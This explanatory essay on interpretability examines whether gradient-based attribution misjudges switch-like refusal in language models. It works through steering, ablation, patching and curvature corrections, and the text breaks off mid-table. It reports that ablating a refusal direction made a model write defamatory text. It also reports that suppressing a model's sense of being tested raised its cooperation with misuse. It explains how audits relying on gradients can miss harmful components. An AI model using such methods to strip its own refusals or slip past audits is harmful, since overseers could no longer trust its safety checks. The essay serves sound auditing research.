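# Do linear approximations fail for refusal and other switch-like safety behaviours in language models?

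## Refusal, activations and what it means to approximate a model linearly

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and researchers call this refusal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Many of their tools use linear approximation, which assumes that a model's output changes in proportion to a change somewhere inside it. This assumption seems odd for refusal at first, because a model mostly either helps or declines, and changing a few words in the request can switch it from one to the other. Whether linear tools give wrong results for refusal depends on where in the model the switch happens and what researchers approximate.

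### From a prompt to a reply

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, made of several "heads", which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, made of simple units called neurons, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that layers read from and add to. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.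 Researchers also use the word for the output of a smaller part, such as a single head or neuron.

After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then either draws a token at random with those probabilities or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal therefore begins as a high logit for the first token of a phrase like "I'm sorry", and the model computes every later token from text that includes that opening.

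Adding vectors in the residual stream is a linear operation, but other steps in the model are nonlinear. Within the layers, attention uses a softmax to divide its weight among positions, and each MLP neuron applies an activation function that is almost flat on one side. After the layers, the final softmax and the choice of a token are also nonlinear. For example, raising the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing) from −6 to −4 raises the probability of refusal from about 0.2% to 1.8%. An equal increase from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%. If refusing and complying each came down to a single token, greedy decoding would switch from always complying to always refusing when the log-odds crossed zero.

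### How models come to refuse

Refusal comes from fine-tuning, further training after a model has learned to predict text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models trained with one of two broad methods, fine-tuning towards desired answers or optimising for answers that people prefer. Companies now often describe the aim of training more broadly. In its *System Card* (2026), the report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution.

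The training does not fully prevent unnecessary refusals or undesirable answers. According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, which include classifiers that block some exchanges. These classifiers act as switches by design. Refusals that the model itself produces are separate, and come from the same layers and residual stream as everything else it writes.

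### Changing an activation, and predicting the change

**Steering** adds a vector to a model's activations while the model runs. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the edit as x′ = x + c·r, where x is the activation, r is the vector and c is the chosen strength; a negative c moves the activation in the opposite direction. For refusal, r is usually the refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. When Arditi and colleagues added it to Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

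**Directional ablation** removes an activation's component along a given direction: x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is the direction scaled to unit length. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation moves each one by the size of its component along r̂. With the refusal direction ablated at every layer and position, Llama-3 8B wrote a defamatory article about a president that it had previously refused to write.

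**Activation patching** replaces one activation with its value from another input, reruns the rest of the model and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They save the model's internal activations on "The Louvre is in", then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation, such as a layer's MLP output, replaced by the saved version. If this raises the logit for "Paris" relative to "Rome", the saved output carried information about the landmark. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so the test doesn't measure how the model represents those.

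**Attribution patching** estimates the result of such a replacement without making it. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a linear approximation. The method computes how fast the output score changes with each number in the activation (the gradient), multiplies each rate by the difference between the two saved activations at that position, and adds up the results. In the Colosseum example, it takes the gradient of the Paris-minus-Rome logit difference on the Colosseum run and multiplies it by the Louvre activation minus the Colosseum activation.

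Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component at once from two forward runs and one backward pass, while exact patching needs a fresh run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Patching each of them exactly would take too many runs to be practical.

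Steering, ablation and activation patching all make a finite change to the activations and run the real network on the result, so the measured effect includes any nonlinearity. That effect is exact for that change on that prompt, but it doesn't show what half or twice the change would do. Attribution patching estimates the effect without making the change, by extending the output's slope at the starting point in a straight line. The estimate is wrong to the extent that the output curves along the way. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a formula that breaks down this error.

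The word "linear" causes some confusion here because steering is also a linear edit. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) observes that most steering work assumes one direction can linearly control a behaviour. But the added vector still passes through all the later layers. If it turns refusal on, this shows that refusal can be controlled along that direction, but not that half the vector would produce half the refusal.

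### The argument in four premises

The case against linear approximation for switch-like safety behaviours runs roughly like this:

1. Small changes inside a model can flip a safety behaviour, while most changes leave it alone.
2. The jump arises inside the network, and not only when the program picks a token or a grader labels the answer.
3. A slope measured away from the jump misjudges what a finite change will do.
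4. People draw safety conclusions from such slopes without exact checks.

All four have to hold for the conclusion to follow, and they are not equally well supported.

There is direct evidence, though from few models, that small internal changes can flip a model from complying to refusing. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) maps the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct along the refusal direction and reports "basins", regions that activations tend to stay in. During the reply to a benign request, each token's activation sits in a basin, and at many positions a second, shallower basin lies in the refusal direction. Steering only the first token of the reply could move the activation into the refusal basin. The second basin does not appear at every position, and the model dates from 2024, but the result fits the argument that moving an activation towards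 refusal has little effect until it crosses a boundary.

It is harder to tell whether the jump happens inside the network, because the usual measurements produce jumps even when the underlying change is smooth. Arditi and colleagues used greedy decoding and scored a reply as 1 if it contained a stock phrase such as "As an AI", and as 0 otherwise. On each prompt, that procedure would turn any smooth rise in the refusal log-odds into a step. Heimersheim and Nanda show the same effect with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model. Patching around layer 17 increased the logit difference modestly but the probability of the right answer sharply. The rank of the right answer jumped near layer 15 and barely changed elsewhere. For this reason, they recommend using the logit difference in exploratory work.

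The argument that linear approximations fail for refusal depends on there being a bend already in the logits. Researchers who do attribution patching normally take the gradient of a logit difference or a log-probability, since the slope of a yes-or-no label is zero almost everywhere. If the switch came entirely from decoding and labelling, those gradients could still be good approximations, and only the refusal rate would look abrupt.

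When a curve bends like this, its slope at one point can underestimate or overestimate the change between two points, depending on where the slope is taken. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that amounts to the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. The slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so using it to predict the effect of going back to 0 gives a change about thirty times too small. The curve is nearly flat there, which is what people mean by saturation. The slope at x = 0 is 5, which gives a prediction about five times too large.

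Transformers contain such flat stretches. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed important components in Pythia-12B, apparently because the attention softmax was saturated, so the gradient was close to zero even though actually replacing the activation would have changed the attention a lot. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For one kind of perturbation, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of all, while exact patching gave a negative one. Neither result is about refusal, and the robotics paper concludes that reliability depends on the model. It is still unsettled how accurate the first-order estimate is in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it "sometimes a poor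 approximation", and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) lists its adequacy as an open problem.

The premise about practice is the weakest as worded. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, to be followed by exact patches on the top candidates, and Kramár and colleagues build that verification into their method. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) followed a similar pattern in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They looked for what drove the behaviour of a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into candidate features, typically about two million in their work. They ranked the features by a first-order estimate, kept the top hundred, then steered the model with each one and had GPT-5 grade the results. They also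 warn that the estimate is rather poor on the plateau of an S-shaped curve.

The features they named got an exact test, but the rest of the two million did not, or at least not because of their attribution scores. Checking only the top of a ranking catches false positives but misses features that the gradient wrongly ranked low, which is the error that saturation tends to produce. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) warns that gradient-based analyses may systematically overlook components that matter, though its experiments used four-layer models trained on toy tasks. As a partial remedy, Kramár and colleagues propose patching random subsets of the remaining components and putting a statistical bound on what the ranking could have missed. The premise is therefore defensible as a claim about negative findings, since the conclusion that nothing else in the model matters for a behaviour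 often rests on gradients alone.

### What an auditor needs to know

Auditors, who examine models for dangerous behaviour before or after release, already use these tools. Anthropic lists attribution graphs, which chart how internal features feed into one another, among the practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic steered an early version of the model away from its internal representations of being tested, to see whether weakening them would make its behaviour worse. The steering strength was 0.1, where 1.0 matches the average size of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength possible before the model's outputs started to degenerate. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly as cooperation with human misuse.

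How worrying that is depends on how behaviour changes as the suppression gets stronger. If it changes in proportion, a moderate rise at 0.1 is a fair guide to what somewhat stronger suppression would do. If it changes at a threshold, the same average could come from a few prompts that flipped completely and many that did not change, and the next small increase in strength might flip many more. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would want results for each prompt at several strengths.

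The practical worry for attribution is that an audit will miss a component that matters. Suppose a component has a slope near zero on every prompt in the audit, but would cause harmful behaviour if its activation moved far enough. An exact intervention of the right size could expose it. With millions of candidates, though, the auditor tests only a short list chosen by slope, and this component will not be on it.

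## Four things "switch-like" can mean

How often a ranking by slope misses a component that matters depends on where the on-off appearance of refusal comes from. There are at least four possible sources, and they don't all make gradients misleading:

1. A program or a grader puts a yes-or-no label on a score that changes smoothly.
2. The refusal log-odds change smoothly, but the probability passes through a steep sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probabilities, and so stays close to 0 or 1 most of the time.
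3. A threshold inside the network makes the log-odds themselves jump. It could lie in the attention softmax, in a neuron's activation function, or in a gate (a component whose state decides whether later components produce the behaviour).
4. The first tokens of the reply, such as "I'm sorry", commit the rest.

One experiment can involve all four. Working back from the number a study reports towards the activation, and ruling out one source at a time, helps to separate them.

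### Labels on a smooth score

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the labelling problem in general terms. If a benchmark reports only whether a score z is above a threshold τ, its result will jump when z crosses τ, even though nothing special happens to z at that point. Its example is about model size, but the same argument applies to steering strength.

Studies of refusal rely heavily on such labels. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* labels each steered reply yes or no on whether it shows the target behaviour and whether it is coherent, then computes the share of replies with two yeses. The stock-phrase check that Arditi and colleagues used counts a reply as a refusal if any of twelve phrases appears anywhere in it, which can steepen a curve by itself. If each sentence of a fifty-sentence reply independently had a 1% chance of containing one of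 the phrases, the check would count 39% of replies as refusals. At 5% per sentence, it would count 92%.

Testing for a labelling effect means keeping the model, prompts and interventions the same and changing only the score. Arditi and colleagues defined a suitable continuous score, mainly because generating full replies is slow. For each model family, they listed the tokens that usually open a refusal ("I" for Llama-3, "I" and "As" for Qwen), added up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the reply, and took the log-odds of the sum. When they added the refusal direction on harmless prompts, the log-odds averaged 7.7 in Llama-3 8B and 0.1 in Llama-3 70B. Both values met their selection rule, which required only a value above zero, but the first corresponds to odds of about 2,000 to 1 in favour of refusing and the second to roughly even odds.

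This score is reliable only if the first token predicts whether the whole reply is a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked this on open-ended questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the chosen tokens opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studies how a small Qwen model declines questions it can't answer, is more cautious. It calls a refusal opening "a propensity, not a guarantee", and scores both the first token and a judge's verdict on the reply. Using both measures seems right for safety refusals too.

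### A smooth score through a steep sigmoid

Suppose the refusal log-odds on some prompt are +6. The probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e^(−6)) = 0.9975. The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which here is 0.00247. Now a patch lowers the log-odds by 8, to −2, and the probability falls to 0.119. The accuracy of the first-order estimate depends on the scale:

| Score | Slope at +6 | Predicted change | True change |
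|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing | 0.00247 | −0.020 | −0.878 |
| Log-probability of refusing | 0.00247 | −0.020 | −2.12 |
| Refusal log-odds | 1 | −8 | −8 |

On the probability scale, the estimate is about 44 times too small. It is even worse on the log-probability scale, because the slope there is 1 − p and the model is already close to the maximum of zero. Log-odds have no maximum and can rise from +6 to +12 as easily as from 0 to +6, so a high probability of refusal doesn't flatten their slope.

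The direction of the patch also matters. Starting from the complying state at −2 and adding 8, the probability slope predicts a rise of 0.840, close to the true 0.878. This is mostly luck, because the curve steepens and then flattens, and the resulting errors nearly cancel. The log-probability slope predicts a rise of 7.05, but the true rise is 2.12.

The log-odds row is exact only because the example assumes that the patch acts on the log-odds in a straight line. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer fairly good evidence that steering can work this way. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, asked whether it would say them, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the logits. They varied the steering strength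 m and the number N of example exchanges in the prompt, and fitted

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α),

where a, b, γ and α are constants. In this formula, a small increase in steering or in examples can flip the answer when the sum is near zero, and does almost nothing to the probability when the sum is far from zero. The predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98.

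Bigelow and colleagues studied personas, not refusal, though post-training suppresses several of these personas. The straight line held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, but broke down when steering was too strong. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

### Which scale to use

On a single prompt, a gradient ranks components in the same order whether the output is measured as log-odds, log-probability or probability. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the log-probability equals the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by 1 − p. For the probability, the factor is p(1 − p). In both cases, every component's estimate on that prompt shrinks by the same factor.

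Averaging over prompts can change the ranking. With log-probabilities, a prompt at log-odds of +6 gets a weight of 0.0025 and a prompt at zero gets 0.5, about 200 times as much. The prompts that the model refuses most firmly therefore barely affect the average, though an auditor might care most about them. Yu and colleagues met the same problem when tracing a model's answers to training documents. In one of their settings, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents using log-probabilities and 35% using log-odds. It recovered all of them when they also kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. They attributed answers to documents rather than activations, but the algebra of the output score is the same.

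Exact patching doesn't need a slope, but its results still depend on the scale. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the ratio measuring how strongly effects concentrated on the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with logit differences. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of that sum. A component that always adds 1 to the logit difference gets the same score whatever the other components are doing, while its score on the probability scale would depend on the starting point.

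Log-odds are the best default for refusal, but they can also saturate. They compare the refusal tokens with all other tokens together, and a patch may act on a token whose logit starts very low. Suppose the refusal token "I" has a logit of 6, "To" has 0, "The" has −5, and all other tokens are negligible. A patch raises "The" by 8, to 3. The slope predicts that the refusal log-odds will fall by 0.05, because "The" initially has almost none of the non-refusal probability, but they actually fall by 3.04. The plain logit difference between "I" and "The" is linear here and falls by exactly 8, but this overstates how much closer the model has come to complying.

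A patch can also damage the model in a way that makes it look eager to comply. If the damaged model gives all 100,000 tokens of a vocabulary the same probability, the log-odds for a single refusal token drop to −11.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a similar false positive for logit differences. Reading some of the replies guards against this error.

The refusal rate still belongs in the results because it is closer to what users experience, but it is a poor guide to rare failures. If a model's log-odds of refusing a dangerous request fall from +12 to +6, its refusal rate falls from 99.9994% to 99.75%, a change that is hard to see on a chart. Over a million such requests, the expected number of failures rises from 6 to about 2,500.

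### A threshold inside the network

Switching to log-odds undoes only the last nonlinearity. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two positions whose scores differ by 6. The larger weight is 0.9975, and the arithmetic is the same as in the table. But the later layers receive the weight rather than its log-odds, so first-order attribution can fail here in a way that no choice of output score repairs.

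The test is to add the vector to one prompt at many closely spaced strengths and plot the first-token log-odds. If the switch comes only from the label or the sigmoid, the plot will be close to a straight line. A flat stretch followed by a steep rise points to a threshold inside the network. A finer grid will usually show that an apparent jump is a steep slope, because standard transformer layers are continuous. The main exception is a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to only a few of many MLPs and a tiny change in the router's input can change which MLPs are used.

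To find the threshold, researchers can record attention weights and neuron activations along the same grid and look for a component that changes at the same strength as the log-odds. If holding that component at its old value removes the rise in log-odds, they have good evidence for a gate. This test could miss a gate if another component takes over.

Some bends in the log-odds come from normalisation. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model normalises it, which discards most of the information about its length and keeps its direction. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) shows that when a push is at right angles to the activation, the cosine of the angle between the result and the push is g/√(1 + g²), where g is the length of the push divided by the length of the activation. The cosine is 0.71 for g = 1, 0.89 for g = 2 and 0.995 for g = 10. Measurements in six model architectures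 matched the formula to two decimal places. A curve that flattens at high strength may therefore reflect only normalisation. A dead zone at low strength is much better evidence of a threshold, because the formula is almost linear when g is small.

### Early commitment and hysteresis

*Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a training method that deliberately uses the way the first tokens commit a model to refusing or responding. The model learns to begin each reply with one of two special markers, one for each choice. After training, the refusal marker made a refusal very likely, though not certain. A developer can adjust how readily the model refuses by setting a threshold on that marker's probability.

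Commitment explains why each reply is either entirely a refusal or entirely compliance, but it doesn't necessarily make the refusal rate respond more sharply to a push. Suppose 98% of replies with a refusing opening end as refusals, and 3% of the others do. If p is the probability that the first token begins a refusal, the overall refusal rate is 0.03 + 0.95p. The rate therefore changes in proportion to any change in p, even though individual replies look switch-like.

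To test for commitment, researchers separate the effect of the opening tokens from the effect of steering. They write the first few tokens themselves, once as a refusal and once as a helpful answer, and let the model continue each with and without steering. If the opening decides the outcome in both conditions, the first tokens commit the model to refusing or answering. If steering still changes the outcome after the same opening, something else is contributing. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) similarly separates the effect of the activations from that of the reasoning text and finds that both contribute to refusal.

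Conversely, the output can change later with no sign of it in the first token. Liu found a single neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that can make the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. At all thirteen strengths, the product was absent from the first six tokens; it first appeared at the eighth, so first-token log-odds would have missed this switch.

Commitment is easy to confuse with **hysteresis**, in which a system doesn't return to its old state when the push that moved it is removed. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21 has hysteresis, because at 20 degrees the heating is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling. The first-token log-odds can't have hysteresis, because the prompt and the added vector determine them completely and nothing carries over from earlier runs at other strengths, so a steep curve isn't evidence of it.

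An earlier push can have a lasting effect on a longer reply through the text the model has already written and through the stored activations from earlier positions, which attention continues to read. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, steering only the first token of a reply led to a refusal in which the later activations also lay in the refusal basin. The effect outlasted the push, but the words of the refusal might explain all of it.

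Liu ran a release test on two harmless behaviours. After the push on the arithmetic neuron stopped, the model still multiplied on only 8% to 33% of prompts. When the test was run on a neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches the model from English to Chinese, Chinese persisted on 83% to 100%. The Chinese text already written was enough to explain this persistence without hysteresis. When Liu gave the unsteered model an opening in Chinese, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 from its ordinary opening.

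To show that a model holds an internal state, an experiment would have to control for the text already written. After steering ends, researchers would copy the text so far into a fresh run that was never steered, and compare the two continuations. If the original run kept refusing and the fresh one didn't, the difference would come from the stored activations. A second test would raise the steering strength slowly during one long reply and then lower it again, to see whether refusal stops at a lower strength than the one at which it started. The text would again need to be the same in both conditions. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) similarly varies steering strength to trace the points at which the behaviour of a model in a feedback loop changes type.

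### What averages conceal

All of these tests require results for individual prompts, but most studies report averages. Suppose 100 prompts each flip abruptly from compliance to refusal, at strengths spread evenly between 2 and 6. The refusal rate is 25% at strength 3, 50% at 4 and 75% at 5. The average rises in a straight line, although no individual prompt responds in proportion to the strength. The average would follow the same line if each prompt's probability of refusal rose steadily from 0 to 1 over that range.

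A researcher can tell the two cases apart by sampling repeatedly, for example by drawing 20 replies to each prompt at strength 4. If refusal flips abruptly for each prompt, the model will refuse about half the prompts all 20 times and never refuse the rest. If refusal changes gradually, the model will refuse most prompts between 6 and 14 times. An abrupt average, however, does imply that refusal flips abruptly for at least some prompts, because at any given strength the average curve can't be steeper than the steepest individual curve.

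Real steering experiments show this kind of mixture. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets the steering strength so that a judge's scores for the replies average 30 out of 100. At that strength, the replies tend to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so few would score near 30.

Averaging can also make abrupt flips look like a sigmoid. If the strengths at which prompts flip follow a bell-shaped distribution, the refusal rate follows an S-curve. For one such distribution, the logistic, the log-odds of the refusal rate are exactly linear in strength, just as they would be if every prompt had smooth log-odds. Researchers therefore have to compute each prompt's log-odds before averaging. This problem slightly weakens the evidence from Bigelow and colleagues, who fitted their formula to average behaviour. They say that it fits the averages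 better than the raw data, so individual prompts may respond more abruptly or less regularly.

### Are the thresholds an artefact of the metric?

A sceptic could reply that the thresholds in refusal come from the way researchers measure it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made a similar argument about emergent abilities, skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. It argued that the suddenness came from the metric. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a steady improvement per token looks like a sudden improvement on whole answers.

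Their evidence was strong for the cases they examined. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. When they rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement became smooth. Larger test sets also showed that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the task, did better than chance.

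Later work disputed how much this explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of multiple-choice questions with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities. The tipping point remained under both scores. This rules out a pure labelling effect, but both scores use probabilities, so a steep sigmoid could still cause the tipping point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps after a change of metric.

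*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which is closer to the averaging problem, compares training runs that differ only in their random seed. It finds that performance falls into two clusters, even when measured by a continuous loss instead of accuracy. As models grow, the share of runs in the successful cluster rises gradually, but performance can still jump within a single series of models.

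For refusal, the sceptic's reply fully explains the labelling case. In its broader form, that any nonlinear score can make a straight line look curved, it also explains the sigmoid. It doesn't explain a threshold in the log-odds of a single prompt, because log-odds are already the metric that the sceptic recommends. It only partly explains early commitment. A graded score for the whole response could smooth out the jump created by the label, but the model would still write one kind of answer after "I'm sorry" and another after "Sure".

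## First-order attribution, its errors and its corrections

If the network has an internal threshold, a better output score won't remove it, and a gradient taken on the flat side of the threshold can badly misestimate the effect of a patch. The error depends on the size of the patch and on how sharply the output bends between the original and patched activations.

### Where the error comes from

Let F be the output score, for example the refusal log-odds. Let a be an activation on the current prompt and a + δ its value on the other prompt, so a patch changes the activation by δ. Let f(t) = F(a + tδ) be the score after a fraction t of that change. Activation patching measures f(1) − f(0). Attribution patching estimates this difference as f′(0), the slope at the start, which equals the gradient g of F at a multiplied by δ. The two agree if the slope is constant from t = 0 to t = 1.

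The slope changes at the rate δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each number in the activation changes. Adding up these changes along the path gives

exact effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where g and H are the values at the starting point. The remainder is there because the curvature itself can change along the path. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.

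Halving the patch halves the first term, but it cuts the curvature term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. In a smooth network the estimate is therefore accurate for small enough patches, unless the slope is exactly zero. But researchers can't choose a small patch, because the difference between the two prompts sets its size. The error also depends on how much of the model they replace. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median relative error of 4.1% for single attention heads and 45.4% for the whole residual stream. In GPT-2 small the figures were 5.1% and 42.1%. Steering also acts on the residual stream, so at high strengths its first-order errors may be closer to the larger figures.

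### A gate that the starting slope misses

Suppose a single activation s controls a gate, and the refusal log-odds are −2 + 8·sigmoid(10(s − 0.5)). At s = 1 the gate is open, the log-odds are +5.95 and the model refuses 99.7% of the time. At s = 0 the gate is closed, the log-odds are −1.95 and the model refuses 12.5% of the time. The first row below compares several estimates of the effect of patching s from 1 to 0. The other rows make the gate steeper by replacing the 10 with larger numbers.

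| Steepness | True change | Slope at s = 1 | Slope and curvature at s = 1 | Slope at the midpoint | Average of ten slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7.89 | −0.53 | −3.16 | −20 | −7.90 |
| 20 | −8.00 | −0.007 | −0.08 | −40 | −7.98 |
| 40 | −8.00 | about 0 | about 0 | −80 | −6.88 |
| 100 | −8.00 | about 0 | about 0 | −200 | −1.06 |
| Exact threshold | −8 | 0 | 0 | none exists | 0 |

In the first row, the slope at s = 1 gives an estimate 15 times too small, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. Adding the curvature term brings the estimate to only 40% of the true change. The third-order term changes the estimate to −11.7, and further terms don't correct it, because the series converges only for changes in s smaller than about 0.59 and this patch changes s by 1.

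*Whose Effect Is It?* proves that multiplying the change in activation by the gradient halfway between the two activations gives an estimate with only a third-order error. Curvature at the midpoint raises or lowers the output at both ends by the same amount, so it cancels in the difference between them. For small patches, the midpoint gradient therefore gives a better estimate than the gradient at either end. In the gate example, though, the midpoint falls on the steepest part of the curve, and the estimate is 2.5 times too large.

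**Integrated gradients** works much better than a single gradient. It averages the gradient over many points on a path from one activation to the other, usually a straight line, and multiplies the average by δ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the key property completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the total change in the output. When only one activation is patched, the method gives the exact effect if it uses enough points. When several activations change together, completeness fixes the total, but each one's share depends on the path.

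Ten slopes are too few when the gate is steep enough. At a steepness of 100, they give an estimate of −1.06 because all ten points miss the narrow rise. Eleven points give −18.2 because one lands in the middle of it. With an exact threshold, the slope is zero on both sides and doesn't exist at the jump, so no average of slopes can recover the change. A researcher has to run the model on both sides of the threshold instead.

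### Early evidence, from 2023 and 2024

The first comparisons of estimated and exact effects gave mixed results. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between one component and a later one. They used it to look for circuits, small sets of connections that carry out a task, and compared the results with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. On average over three tasks, ranking edges by the first-order estimate recovered the known circuits better than a slower method based on exact patches.

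The estimates themselves were poor. For a small model completing the documentation of Python functions, the estimated and exact effects had an R² of only 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that attribution patching overstates effects by about a factor of two, but disagreement between the two sets of effects could produce a similar slope without any overall tendency to overestimate. If the two sets were equally spread, an ordinary least-squares line would have a slope equal to their correlation, which is about 0.52 when R² is 0.27.

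They had better evidence for individual edges. When they moved the most overestimated edge gradually from its original value to its replacement, the score rose quickly and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overstated the total change. The other outliers showed the same pattern. This is the opposite of the gate example, where the curve starts flat.

They also pointed out that some output scores give a slope of zero for every component. One is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unpatched run. It is zero before the patch and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where every slope is zero.

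Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can miss important components when attention is saturated, and they developed AtP* to correct this. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at the current and earlier positions. AtP* recomputes those weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward runs. In their example from Pythia-12B, it removed most of the false negatives. The same approach would give the correct result in the gate example if s fed directly into the gate and everything after the gate were linear. The exact change in the sigmoid is −0.987, and multiplying by 8 gives −7.89. If there were several layers between s and the gate, however, the gate would still be approximated by its gradient,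 because the method recomputes only the first step after the patch.

AtP* also corrects for errors that arise when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a true total of 0.5. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −5, an error of 11%, the estimated total is zero and the component falls to the bottom of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer. Two of the worst false negatives it corrected had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

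### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang (2026) took a more general approach and computed the second-order term of the expansion. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the Hessian H has about 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. A program can compute this product by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. In Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

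The same product gives a warning sign, which they call the **reliability score**:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|.

When R is close to 0, curvature along the patch barely matters, at least near the starting point. When R is close to 1, the curvature term is about as large as the first-order estimate and could double or cancel it. For the gate with a steepness of 10, R is 4.9.

Tests of the correction covered models from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B and three kinds of task. In the name-copying task, the model continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the patches come from a version with the names swapped. In the number-comparison task, the model gives the end year of a war that began in a given year. In the factual task, it completes factual statements. For the number and factual tasks, the patches come from a copy of the prompt with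 one token replaced by a random one.

The table shows average errors, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five heads or other components with the largest true effects. A dash means that integrated gradients would have taken too long.

| Task and model | First-order estimate | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
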